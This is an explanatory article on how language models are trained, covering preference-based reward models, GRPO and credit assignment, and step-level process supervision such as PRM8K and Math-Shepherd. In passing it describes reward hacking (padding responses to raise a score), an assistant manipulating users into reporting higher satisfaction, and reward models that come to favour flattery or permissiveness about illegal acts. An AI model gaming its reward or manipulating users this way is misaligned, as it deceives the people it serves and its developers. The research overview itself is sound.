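# Training language models on reasoning steps and concepts instead of response preferences

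## How language models are trained on judgments of whole responses

Developers first train a large language model, a program that produces text, to continue ordinary text. Later they train it to produce the continuations people want, usually with feedback on complete responses, such as a judgment that one answer is better than another or that an answer is correct. A response may be thousands of words long, and the judgment does not show which line of reasoning or idea earned it. Several lines of research modify this standard procedure to supply the missing detail. Some methods score each step of a solution, some score a response against separate written criteria, and others work with concepts, the ideas behind the wording.

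### Predicting the next token

Before a language model reads a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the model as a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over a vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce. After "Water boils at 100 degrees", the network might give "Celsius" a probability of 0.80 and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. To write a response, the software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

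The language model in training can be seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, calls such a rule a policy.

Next-token prediction trains the policy to give high probability to the token that comes next in a text. The usual loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the text continues with "Celsius" and the policy gave it 0.80, the loss is 0.22. If the policy had given it 0.01, the loss would be 4.6, and training would change the policy's parameters much more. Xiao and Zhu class this as self-supervised learning because the right answers are already in the text and nobody has to label them. Developers can therefore run it on enormous amounts of text, in a first stage they call pre-training.

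Pre-training gives very fine-grained feedback, since every token gets its own loss. The feedback is also very literal, so a model that predicts "car" is penalized when the text continues with "automobile".

### Instruction tuning

A pre-trained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the ideas behind post-training to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as machine learning. The first step is simple. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue next-token prediction on them. This is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning.

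In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert explains that a template turns each conversation into one sequence of tokens, with markers separating the system's background instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies. The loss is the same as in pre-training, but it usually counts only the assistant's tokens, so the model learns to write replies rather than user messages. Developers also make the parameter updates 10 to 100 times smaller than in pre-training to keep the model from fitting too closely to a narrower set of texts.

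Lambert estimates that about a million prompts are enough for a strong starting point, though the amount of text in instruction sets has grown quickly. The set for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, held about 300 million tokens. The set for Olmo 3, roughly a year later, held about 20 billion, because models that reason at length need long worked examples.

The method is limited to showing the model answers to copy. It cannot mark an answer as bad, and someone has to produce the good ones.

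### Learning from comparisons

In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says the main reason for collecting preferences is that people and models can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it. So an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and chooses one. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B is a vague statement that light interacts with the atmosphere and that it is all just physics. The annotator picks A. The dataset records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not whether the annotator chose A for its physics or its tone. A response-level preference is this kind of judgment, that one complete response is better than another, with no indication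 of which part made it better.

Some interfaces also record how strongly an annotator prefers one response to the other. Annotators for early versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, used an eight-point scale that allowed no ties. Almost everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Software can also build the pairs without annotators. In mathematics, it can label a correct solution "chosen" and an incorrect one "rejected". For a prompt that requires a lower-case answer, developers can sample one response with that requirement in the prompt and one without it, then confirm which response complies with a few lines of code.

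The next task is to turn comparisons into scores. The standard tool is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If r(A) is the logarithm of A's strength, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

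If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives A a probability of 0.82 of winning. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability, and a single score has no meaning on its own. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation".

A reward model learns to produce these scores. Developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number, read at the last token of the response. They adjust the parameters so that the formula gives high probability to the choices annotators made. The loss is again a negative logarithm. If the annotator chose A in the example above, the loss is 0.20. If the annotator chose B, it is 1.70, and training pushes B's score up and A's down. Meta added a margin to this loss for Llama 2, so that a strongly preferred response had to outscore the other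 by more. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale. The margin reflected how strongly annotators preferred a response, but not why. A single score still combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model. Its loss widens the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, each measured relative to the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns.

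### Reinforcement learning on one score per response

With a reward model in hand, developers can let the policy learn from its own attempts. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters. Then the cycle repeats, often for thousands of batches. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the book's chapter on these algorithms, reduces them to one expression, the policy gradient:

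change in parameters ∝ (how good the token was) × (the direction that makes the token more likely)

The update makes the token more probable in that context if the first factor is positive, and less probable if it is negative. The size of the factor determines how strong the update is.

For the first factor, most methods use an advantage, which measures how much better a response or step did than expected. Suppose two responses have rewards of 7 and 9. Using the raw rewards would make both responses more likely. Subtracting the average of 8 gives −1 and +1, so the update makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely. Averaged over many samples, both versions update the model in the same direction, but subtracting the average removes a lot of noise.

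In classical reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program that plays a video game, can collect a reward after every action. A language model takes hundreds or thousands of actions per response, one for each token, and typically gets one reward at the end. Many implementations treat the whole response as a single action, so they do no credit assignment within it, which would mean working out which parts of the response helped or hurt the result.

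Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work, trains another network, the value model, to estimate at each token how much reward is still to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training open models for mathematics, raises two objections to this. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. Also, the reward model usually scores only the last token, so the value model has little training signal for the earlier ones.

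There is a second difficulty, which concerns the reward itself. A reward model is a stand-in for human judgment, fitted to a limited set of responses, and a policy under training pressure will find text that scores well for the wrong reasons. If annotators tended to pick longer answers, padding may raise the score. This is reward hacking: raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The common precaution is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

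objective = average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. PPO typically applies this penalty at each token. The training signal therefore shows quite precisely where a response departs from the frozen copy, but not where the response went right or wrong.

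### Checkable answers and GRPO

Some tasks do not require a reward model. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. This produces an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result and is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Models trained this way generally write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Users often never see it. For example, the format OpenAI released with its gpt-oss models puts the reasoning in an "analysis" channel, which is hidden from the user, and the reply in a "final" channel. Training that checks only the final answer still changes the probabilities of the tokens in the chain of thought.

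The algorithm that *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes as the workhorse of this kind of training is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it as a way to do without the value model. For each question the policy writes a group of responses, and the group's own average serves as the expectation:

advantage of a response = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

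Suppose the policy writes three solutions to one problem, and two of them reach the right answer. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.67. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines the standard deviation with the group size as the divisor, which gives 0.47 here. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two correct solutions an advantage of +0.71 and the wrong one −1.41. (Software that divides by the group size minus one gives +0.58 and −1.15.) GRPO then gives every token of a response that response's advantage, so every token in the wrong solution gets −1.41, including those in sound lines before the mistake.

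Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses. If only one response in such a group is correct, its advantage is about +7.9, while each of the 63 failures gets about −0.13. *RePO* (2025) points out that every advantage is zero when all the responses earn the same reward. This happens on questions that are too easy or too hard for the current policy, and generating those responses uses computation but teaches the model almost nothing.

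The rest of the algorithm mostly keeps the updates stable. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping rule, which stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the response was sampled. It also averages over the length of each response, so a token in a 1,000-token solution has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token solution with the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* kept the drift penalty, with a β of 0.04. Many later implementations set β to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, but *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) still gives the advantage formula in the same form.

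*DeepSeekMath* tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters, using about 144,000 questions. The trained model solved 88.2% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 51.7% of the harder MATH set. It beat its instruction-tuned starting point on every benchmark in the comparison, including those outside the training topics. The rewards came from a reward model whose training data relied on checks of the answers, whereas later work used a pure outcome reward. In a side experiment on a smaller model, fine-tuning on correct solutions worked clearly better when they came from the current policy than when they came from the starting model, which supports learning from fresh attempts. The difference appeared late in training, once the current policy had become less similar to the starting model.

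### Smaller units of feedback

Whole-response feedback is a convention. Lambert lists several alternatives to pairwise comparison, including written critiques and labels on individual tokens or stretches of text. According to Lambert, these signals are richer but harder to collect, and few developers use them extensively.

One natural unit to judge is the step, a distinct part of a solution that a judge can assess separately. A step may be a line of reasoning or one action of an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. Training with feedback on individual steps is called process supervision, and a reward model that scores each step is called a process reward model (PRM). *DeepSeekMath* already included a version of GRPO with a PRM alongside the outcome version. A judgment can also be divided by criterion. A rubric lists written criteria, usually with weights, and a response earns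 points on each. A medical answer might gain points for naming the right drug and lose some for leaving out a dangerous interaction, wherever these occur in the text.

The remaining unit is the concept, but "concept-level" training has two meanings. In the first, a concept is an idea that different words can express, and the model learns to predict the idea instead of the exact next token, so that "car" and "automobile" could both count as right. This changes the target of next-token prediction and needs no judgment of quality. In the second, a concept is a property that different responses can share, such as truthfulness, and developers change the reward in reinforcement learning to favor responses that have it, without changing how the model predicts tokens.

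## Why a judgment of the whole response fails to reward steps and concepts

A piece of school arithmetic shows what happens when every token of a response gets the same credit. Pens cost £2 per pack of 3, and a buyer wants 12 pens and has a £1 voucher. The buyer needs 4 packs, which cost £8, and pays £7. Suppose the policy writes these three solutions:

| Solution | Number of packs | Cost of packs | After the voucher | Reward | Advantage of every token |
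|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 1 | +0.71 |
| B | 12 ÷ 3 = 3 (wrong) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 + 1 = 7 (wrong) | 1 | +0.71 |
| C | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 + 1 = 9 (wrong) | 0 | −1.41 |

Solution B has one pack too few and adds the voucher instead of subtracting it. The first error lowers the total by £2 and the second raises it by £2, so the final answer is still correct. Solution C contains only the voucher error, so its answer is £9.

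A program that checks the final answer gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the GRPO formula turns these into the advantages in the last column. Training then makes both of B's errors more likely and discourages C's two correct lines. The correct division appears in A and C, so its advantages add up to −0.71 if the solutions are equally long. The incorrect division appears only in B and gets +0.71, so the update from this group pushes the policy toward writing that 12 divided by 3 is 3.

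This is the credit assignment problem. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO gives every token the same credit, which wastes part of each update on uninformative tokens and weakens the signal at the decisive ones. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that this uniform credit follows from rewarding only the result. At any token, the reward still to come is the same final reward, and GRPO subtracts the same group average from it, so the credit doesn't depend on the token's position.

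Mishra and colleagues also trained a small model, Nemotron-4B, on GSM8K and measured what each response in a group contributed to the update. The contributions spanned only about two independent directions, whether the group had two, four or eight responses. Larger groups still sped up learning, apparently by giving a better estimate of those directions. The link to uniform credit is partly a hypothesis, and the measurements come from one model and one dataset.

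The same thing happens when a model uses tools. According to *TACO* (2026), training reinforces a tool call whenever the whole run ends correctly, even if the call contributed nothing. It also penalizes a correct call when a later one makes the answer wrong.

Whether B's reward is a mistake depends on what the developer wants. If the developer wants only correct answers, the reward is right. If the reward should also reflect valid reasoning, it is a mistake, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) counts a correct answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive. Most current training aims only for correct answers by default. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) observes that developers rarely reward the chain of thought directly because this is hard in practice.

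### What averaging over many samples recovers

The three solutions above are a tiny, unlucky sample. B's errors cancel only because a pack costs exactly twice the voucher's value. At £3 a pack, the same errors would give £10 instead of £11 and receive no reward. Over many problems and attempts, bad steps should lead to wrong answers more often than good steps do, and training can use that difference.

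Suppose the policy divides correctly in 80% of its attempts at the pen problem and subtracts the voucher in 70%, independently of the division. An attempt succeeds if both steps are right (56% of attempts) or both are wrong (6%), for a total of 62%. The success rate is 70% among attempts with the correct division and 30% among the rest. Before GRPO normalizes by the standard deviation, the correct division therefore has an average advantage of 0.70 − 0.62 = +0.08, and the incorrect one has −0.32. Training on enough attempts favors the correct division, although nobody labelled it.

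Learning from the final reward takes a lot of data. Each attempt earns either 0 or 1, so we can learn little about an average effect of 0.08 from a single attempt. It takes about 33 attempts with the correct division for the standard error of their average reward to fall to 0.08. Mishra and colleagues describe one sample as giving an unbiased but high-variance estimate of a step's value. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) shows why long responses make this worse. If each token makes its own contribution to the result, GRPO's update for a token mixes that contribution with those of all the other tokens, which can easily obscure it in a long response.

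Even with more data, averaging measures how often a step leads to a right answer under the current policy, not whether the step is correct. If the policy subtracted the voucher in only 40% of attempts, the incorrect division would succeed 60% of the time and the correct one 40%, so training would favor the error. Training would probably fix this fault in this example, because subtracting the voucher succeeds 80% of the time and would therefore become more common. Once the policy subtracted the voucher more than half the time, the correct division would succeed more often than the incorrect one.

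*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) develops this defence into a theory of GRPO. It accepts that a pre-trained model can produce many faulty chains of thought that reach the right answer, but argues that answer-only rewards still reinforce rigorous reasoning. As the pen example shows, any such argument depends on correct reasoning reaching the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Theorists have also proved that outcome data is enough for learning about steps under certain conditions.

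In practice, solutions like B are common. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the correct solutions that various models produced. In a simulation that used a model's success rate on a problem to represent its stage of learning, these solutions were most frequent early on and became much rarer later, as the averaging argument predicts. Explicit information about the flaws still helped. When the researchers used another model, Qwen3-32B, to detect the flawed solutions and treated them in training like wrong answers, results improved significantly over ordinary answer-only training, although the gains came slowly at first.

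*Know When to Stop* (2026) describes a remedy for solutions like C. The method, VPPO, uses a process reward model to find the first wrong step in a failed solution, then rewards the lines before it and penalizes the rest.

### An early comparison of outcome and process feedback

Researchers had measured the gap between right answers and right reasoning before GRPO existed. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of these two kinds of feedback on a natural language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

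For outcome feedback, the researchers prompted the model with five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions with the correct final answer, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle. This procedure would train the model on Solution B, including its errors, and discard Solution C. For process feedback, they trained the model on the dataset's human-written solutions, which show every step.

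The paper reports two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of test problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error, which it calls trace error, is the share of correctly answered problems in whose solutions human annotators found at least one wrong step. At test time the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

| Training | Selection method | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
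|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome feedback | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training gave nearly the same final-answer error, although outcome feedback used only 1 to 4 tokens of human-provided text per question, compared with hundreds for a full solution. But when the outcome-trained reward model made the selection, the model trained on outcomes had almost three times the reasoning error of the model trained on human solutions.

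These error rates are rough because annotators checked 200 correctly answered problems per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators found it, and 31.7% if one annotator was enough. The faults could also be milder than those in Solution B. In an example the researchers picked as a bad case, the arithmetic about a man's face masks is correct, but the model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

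The outcome-trained reward model learned about steps from final answers alone, which supports the averaging defence. It was trained to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions nevertheless agreed more often with human labels of the steps (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used this reward model in reinforcement learning, starting again from the prompted model, reasoning error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

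They warn that this may not happen outside mathematics. In mathematics, wrong steps rarely lead to right answers, so rewarding the outcome also rewards much of the process. In other settings, a bad process may improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting higher satisfaction. OpenAI's later *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found step-level supervision more reliable in mathematics, but likewise left open how far its results would extend beyond it.

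### Instruction tuning copies every token

Training on the human-written solutions in that experiment was a form of instruction tuning. It gave the model a target for every step, which a final-answer check does not. But the instruction-tuning loss also fails to single out the tokens that matter, because it counts every token of the sample answer equally.

Suppose the sample answer to the pen problem begins with "Happy to help!" and later subtracts the voucher. If the policy gave "Happy" a probability of 0.10 and the minus sign 0.90, the losses on those tokens are 2.3 and 0.11. The greeting produces the larger loss, although the answer depends on the minus sign. The size of the correction depends on how unexpected a token was, which has little to do with its importance. If the sample answer were Solution B, the policy would learn to copy both errors along with the correct result.

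### One preference, several explanations

Preference data leaves a similar gap for concepts. Suppose an annotator chooses a response that is longer, politer and more accurate than the alternative. Any of the three qualities could explain the choice. To see what a reward model can learn from it, let the score be a weighted sum:

score = a × length + b × politeness + c × accuracy

Suppose a reward model gives length, politeness and accuracy the weights a, b and c. If the chosen response is ahead by one unit on each, the difference in scores is a + b + c. This difference is 1 for a model that counts only length (a = 1, b = c = 0), and also for one that counts only politeness or one that counts only accuracy. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore gives all three models the same probability for the annotator's choice (0.73) and the same loss (0.31). Training on this pair doesn't favor any of the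 three, even though they would train very different policies.

Adding more pairs can help separate the three qualities only if the qualities don't all rise together in the new pairs. Suppose an annotator prefers a short, blunt and accurate response to a long, polite and inaccurate one. The accuracy-only model gives this choice a probability of 0.73, while the length-only and politeness-only models give it 0.27. Length and politeness move together in both kinds of pair, so separating them takes a third kind. In general, a dataset needs at least as many independent contrasts as there are qualities to tell apart, and many examples of each because annotators are inconsistent.

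Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested how well real reward models separate such qualities in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They had a language model rewrite responses to strengthen one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. A second rewrite produced a matching plain version, to cancel out side effects of the rewriting. Three people judged each pair. Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness.

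Part of the explanation is the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the choice was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The researchers conclude that reward models can turn slight patterns in the data into strong preferences.

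They then added the missing contrasts by taking training pairs in which neither response had the feature, rewriting the rejected response to include it, and training the reward model to score the chosen response higher. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. Performance on a general benchmark for reward models barely changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the new pairs overcorrected models that did not favor these features more than people did. Varied comparisons can therefore separate possible explanations for a preference, but someone has to know which contrasts to add and how many.

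### Finding the concepts in preference data

Testing five features requires choosing them in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features automatically in seven preference datasets. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and took the difference between the two responses in each pair. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to represent each difference with about 4 active features out of a possible 32. A language model described the features in words. Finally, they used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

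On LMArena, users vote between the answers of two models. Headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning there by 19 percentage points. Refusing the request lowered it by 31, and the winning response was often unsafe. Annotators for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset instead favored refusals of violent or illegal requests. Jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. Developers often train a single reward model on a mix of such datasets, so it has to fit contradictory choices.

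In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning, so hostility to the topic probably doesn't explain the drop. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on these confounded preferences could still learn to penalize the topic everywhere, even in answers to users who ask about it.

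Finding a feature can let researchers correct the data. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no clear loss on other questions. Other researchers use features from inside a model to reshape the reward itself.

The method can find a preference only where the responses differ. If both responses in every pair are polite, the data can't show whether annotators prefer politeness. The method also finds only correlations, so it cannot show that a feature caused an annotator's choice. The features don't capture everything that matters, since they achieved about 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely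 to capture correctness.

Language models now often replace human annotators, and their judgments also have hidden patterns. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied the same approach to the choices of gpt-5.1, claude-sonnet-4.5 and gemini-3-flash-preview on 27,734 pairs of responses. All three models tended to choose those that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to prefer flexibility and acceptance of uncertainty.

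Gpt-5.1 also chose responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Some of this apparent favoritism toward its own family may be a preference about refusals, because in about a quarter of the cases where it chose the OpenAI response and people did not, one response fulfilled an inappropriate request and the other refused it. The readable features predicted the judges' choices only modestly, scoring 0.61 to 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Methods whose features were much harder to interpret scored 0.81 to 0.84.

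Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, studied a reward through its effects on the policy. They saved copies of the policy at several points in training and had a language model describe how the policy's responses changed. From these descriptions they selected the objective that best explained the reward, then the one that best explained the remainder, and so on. The result is a short weighted list of objectives in plain words. New policies trained on such lists earned more than 90% of the reward that the original policies earned.

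For an open-source reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, one such list gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear practical advice, 0.27 to longer responses and 0.08 to greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. The last objective is hard to find. Across 34 trials, the method found a misaligned objective in 58.8%, according to a language model that checked the lists. Asking a language model to propose objectives from a sample of responses never found one. Even a close fit doesn't settle which qualities are being rewarded. If specific answers become longer during training, a list that gives more weight to length and less to specificity may fit the reward almost as well.

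## Labelling the steps of a solution

A dataset for process supervision consists of problems, solutions that a model wrote, and a label for each step. A reward model trained on such data can learn to give Solution B's wrong division a low score even though B's final answer is right. Whoever builds the dataset has to decide where one step ends and the next begins, what each label means, and who or what assigns the labels.

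### What counts as a step

A language model produces a stream of tokens, so researchers need a way to divide it into steps. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early to save computation, finds no agreed definition of a step in the literature. The most common method is to cut the text at fixed markers such as blank lines. Other researchers treat every sentence or even every token as a step, or ask a language model to divide the text.

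Very small steps are hard to judge. The fragment "So the number of packs is" makes no claim that could be right or wrong. Small steps also take more work to label, since each one needs its own label. Very large steps bring back the problem that step labels were meant to solve. If all of Solution C's working counts as one step, a negative label marks two correct lines as wrong along with the incorrect one. Even a single sentence can be too large. For example, "12 ÷ 3 = 3, so the packs cost 3 × 2 = 6" contains a false division and a valid multiplication.

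Fixed markers can also cut in the wrong place. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that a reward model may penalize a valid partial step because the cut fell at an awkward point in the sentence. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) instead cuts where the model assigned a low probability to the token it chose, on the theory that the model was making a decision there. *Believe Your Model* (2026) found that cutting only at the most uncertain tokens made the steps much too short, so it added a minimum length. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) cuts at specific tokens in the chain of thought, with extra rules for sentences that contain several of them, so that every step expresses a complete thought.

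A long program may have hundreds of lines, so *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) treats each function of code as a step instead of each line. It prompts the model to put the main function first, move separate operations into helper functions and begin each function with a short description. In a program that finds the median of two sorted lists, for example, the main function sets out a binary search, one helper looks up the values around a possible dividing point, and another checks whether that point is correct. Someone can judge each of these functions separately, but would find it difficult to judge a line that only increases a counter.

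For an agent, a step is usually an action together with the reasoning that led to it. *FaithMed* (2026), which trains models to answer medical questions from published evidence, defines a step as a thought plus an action, such as a search or an answer. It judges each step only on the criteria that apply at that point. The model has to ask a good question in the opening step, acquire evidence when it searches, and, once a search has returned something, appraise and apply it in the next step.

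### What a label asserts

A label can indicate whether a step is correct, whether it is useful, or whether the solution is still likely to succeed after it. The pen problem shows how these labels differ. The last column below uses the earlier assumption that the policy divides correctly in 80% of its attempts and subtracts the voucher in 70%.

| First step | Correct? | Useful? | Chance of reaching £7 afterwards |
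|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | Yes | Yes | 70% |
| 12 is an even number | Yes | No | 62%, the same as before the step |
| 12 ÷ 3 = 3 | No | No | 30% |

Whether a step is correct depends only on the problem and the steps so far, but the chance of reaching the right answer also depends on which policy finishes the solution. In the earlier calculation, a policy that usually fails to subtract the voucher is more likely to reach the right answer after the wrong division than after the right one.

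In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, argue that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct. They class a model that predicts future success as a value model, like the one in PPO. Many researchers nevertheless train "process reward models" on labels that measure the chance of success, so readers can't tell from the name alone what a score means.

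Models trained on the two kinds of label also catch different errors. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, trained one model on labels of correctness and another on the chance of success. On a benchmark of flawed solutions, the correctness model was better at detecting errors in early steps, and the chance-of-success model was better in later steps. A model trained on both did better than either throughout. One likely reason is that a policy has plenty of room to recover from an early error, so its chance of success may not fall by much.

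Usefulness matters most for agents. *CodeTool* (2025), in which a model calls tools by writing code, scores each call twice. The first score reflects whether the code is correct and runs. The second reflects whether the call helps to complete the task, and it penalizes redundant calls and wrong choices of tool even when the code runs correctly.

### Human labels: PRM800K

The best-known set of human step labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI collected for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) to compare process with outcome supervision. The problems came from MATH, and a model built on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The researchers first collected solutions with each step on its own line, kept those with the right answer and fine-tuned the model on them once, only to teach it that format.

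Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Their instructions defined a neutral step as appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress toward the solution, and everything else is negative. The scale therefore combines correctness with usefulness. For example, "12 is an even number" would be neutral and "12 ÷ 3 = 4" would be positive. Elsewhere the paper instead describes neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones. The neutral label let the researchers postpone deciding how to treat such steps. When they later turned step scores into a score for a whole solution, counting neutral as positive worked best. This removes most of the usefulness judgment, so the labels mainly reflect correctness.

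Labelers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because one might have biased them toward its method. They stopped at the first negative step. Solution C would get two positive labels and a negative one. Solution B would get a single negative label on its division, and nobody would label its later voucher error. Stopping there saves work, and labelers don't have to decide whether "3 × 2 = 6" is correct when the 3 is wrong. Lightman and colleagues also wanted a fair comparison with outcome supervision, and labels beyond the first error would have given process supervision an even larger information advantage.

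In the first phase of collection, labelers judged several alternative continuations at every step and could write their own if all were bad. This was inefficient because the alternatives were often repetitive and labelers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. This phase supplied only about 5% of the data.

In the second phase, the researchers gave labelers whole solutions that were hard to judge. The current best reward model scored many solutions to each problem, and labelers saw the highest-scoring ones with a wrong final answer. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each, so a human label was likely to improve the model. The researchers ran ten such rounds and retrained the reward model between them.

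"Let's Verify Step by Step" also tested this selection strategy in a simulation, with its largest reward model replacing the human labelers. Choosing convincing solutions, most of them wrong, made training about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. Retraining the selecting model along the way, as in the collection of PRM800K, was unstable in the simulation and brought no improvement.

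Because of this strategy, only 13.2% of the solutions in the second phase ended in a correct answer, although 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct. Labellers therefore saw many solutions like C and relatively few like B, in which a flawed step leads to the right answer.

To control quality, the researchers labelled 30 test problems themselves and accepted only candidates who agreed with their labels at least 75% of the time. They also hid test problems in the later work and removed labelers whose quality slipped too far. They collected 1,085,590 labels, and after discarding quality-control items and unfinished tasks, they had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 labels per solution. The 75% threshold gives an idea of the typical error, since even trained people disagree about whether a step is reasonable or makes progress.

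### Sampled continuations: Math-Shepherd

Human labelling on this scale is too expensive for most developers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced it with a procedure that needs only the correct final answer to each problem. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to that answer, and estimate it as follows:

1. Take a solution and cut it off after the step in question.
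2. Have a language model, the "completer", finish the solution N times.
3. Compare each final answer with the correct one.

The results give two possible labels:

soft label = number of continuations that reach the correct answer / N

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, otherwise 0

Suppose the software cuts Solution B after "12 ÷ 3 = 3" and the completer finishes it eight times. Three continuations reach £7, some by going back to correct the division and others by adding the voucher, a second error that cancels the first. The soft label is 3/8 = 0.375. The hard label is 1, so the wrong division counts as a good step. These counts are illustrative, but the problem is general. If each continuation has a 30% chance of reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%.

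The opposite error occurs on difficult problems. Suppose a step is correct but the completer can finish the solution from there only 5% of the time. All eight continuations will fail in 66% of cases, and the step's hard label will then be "bad".

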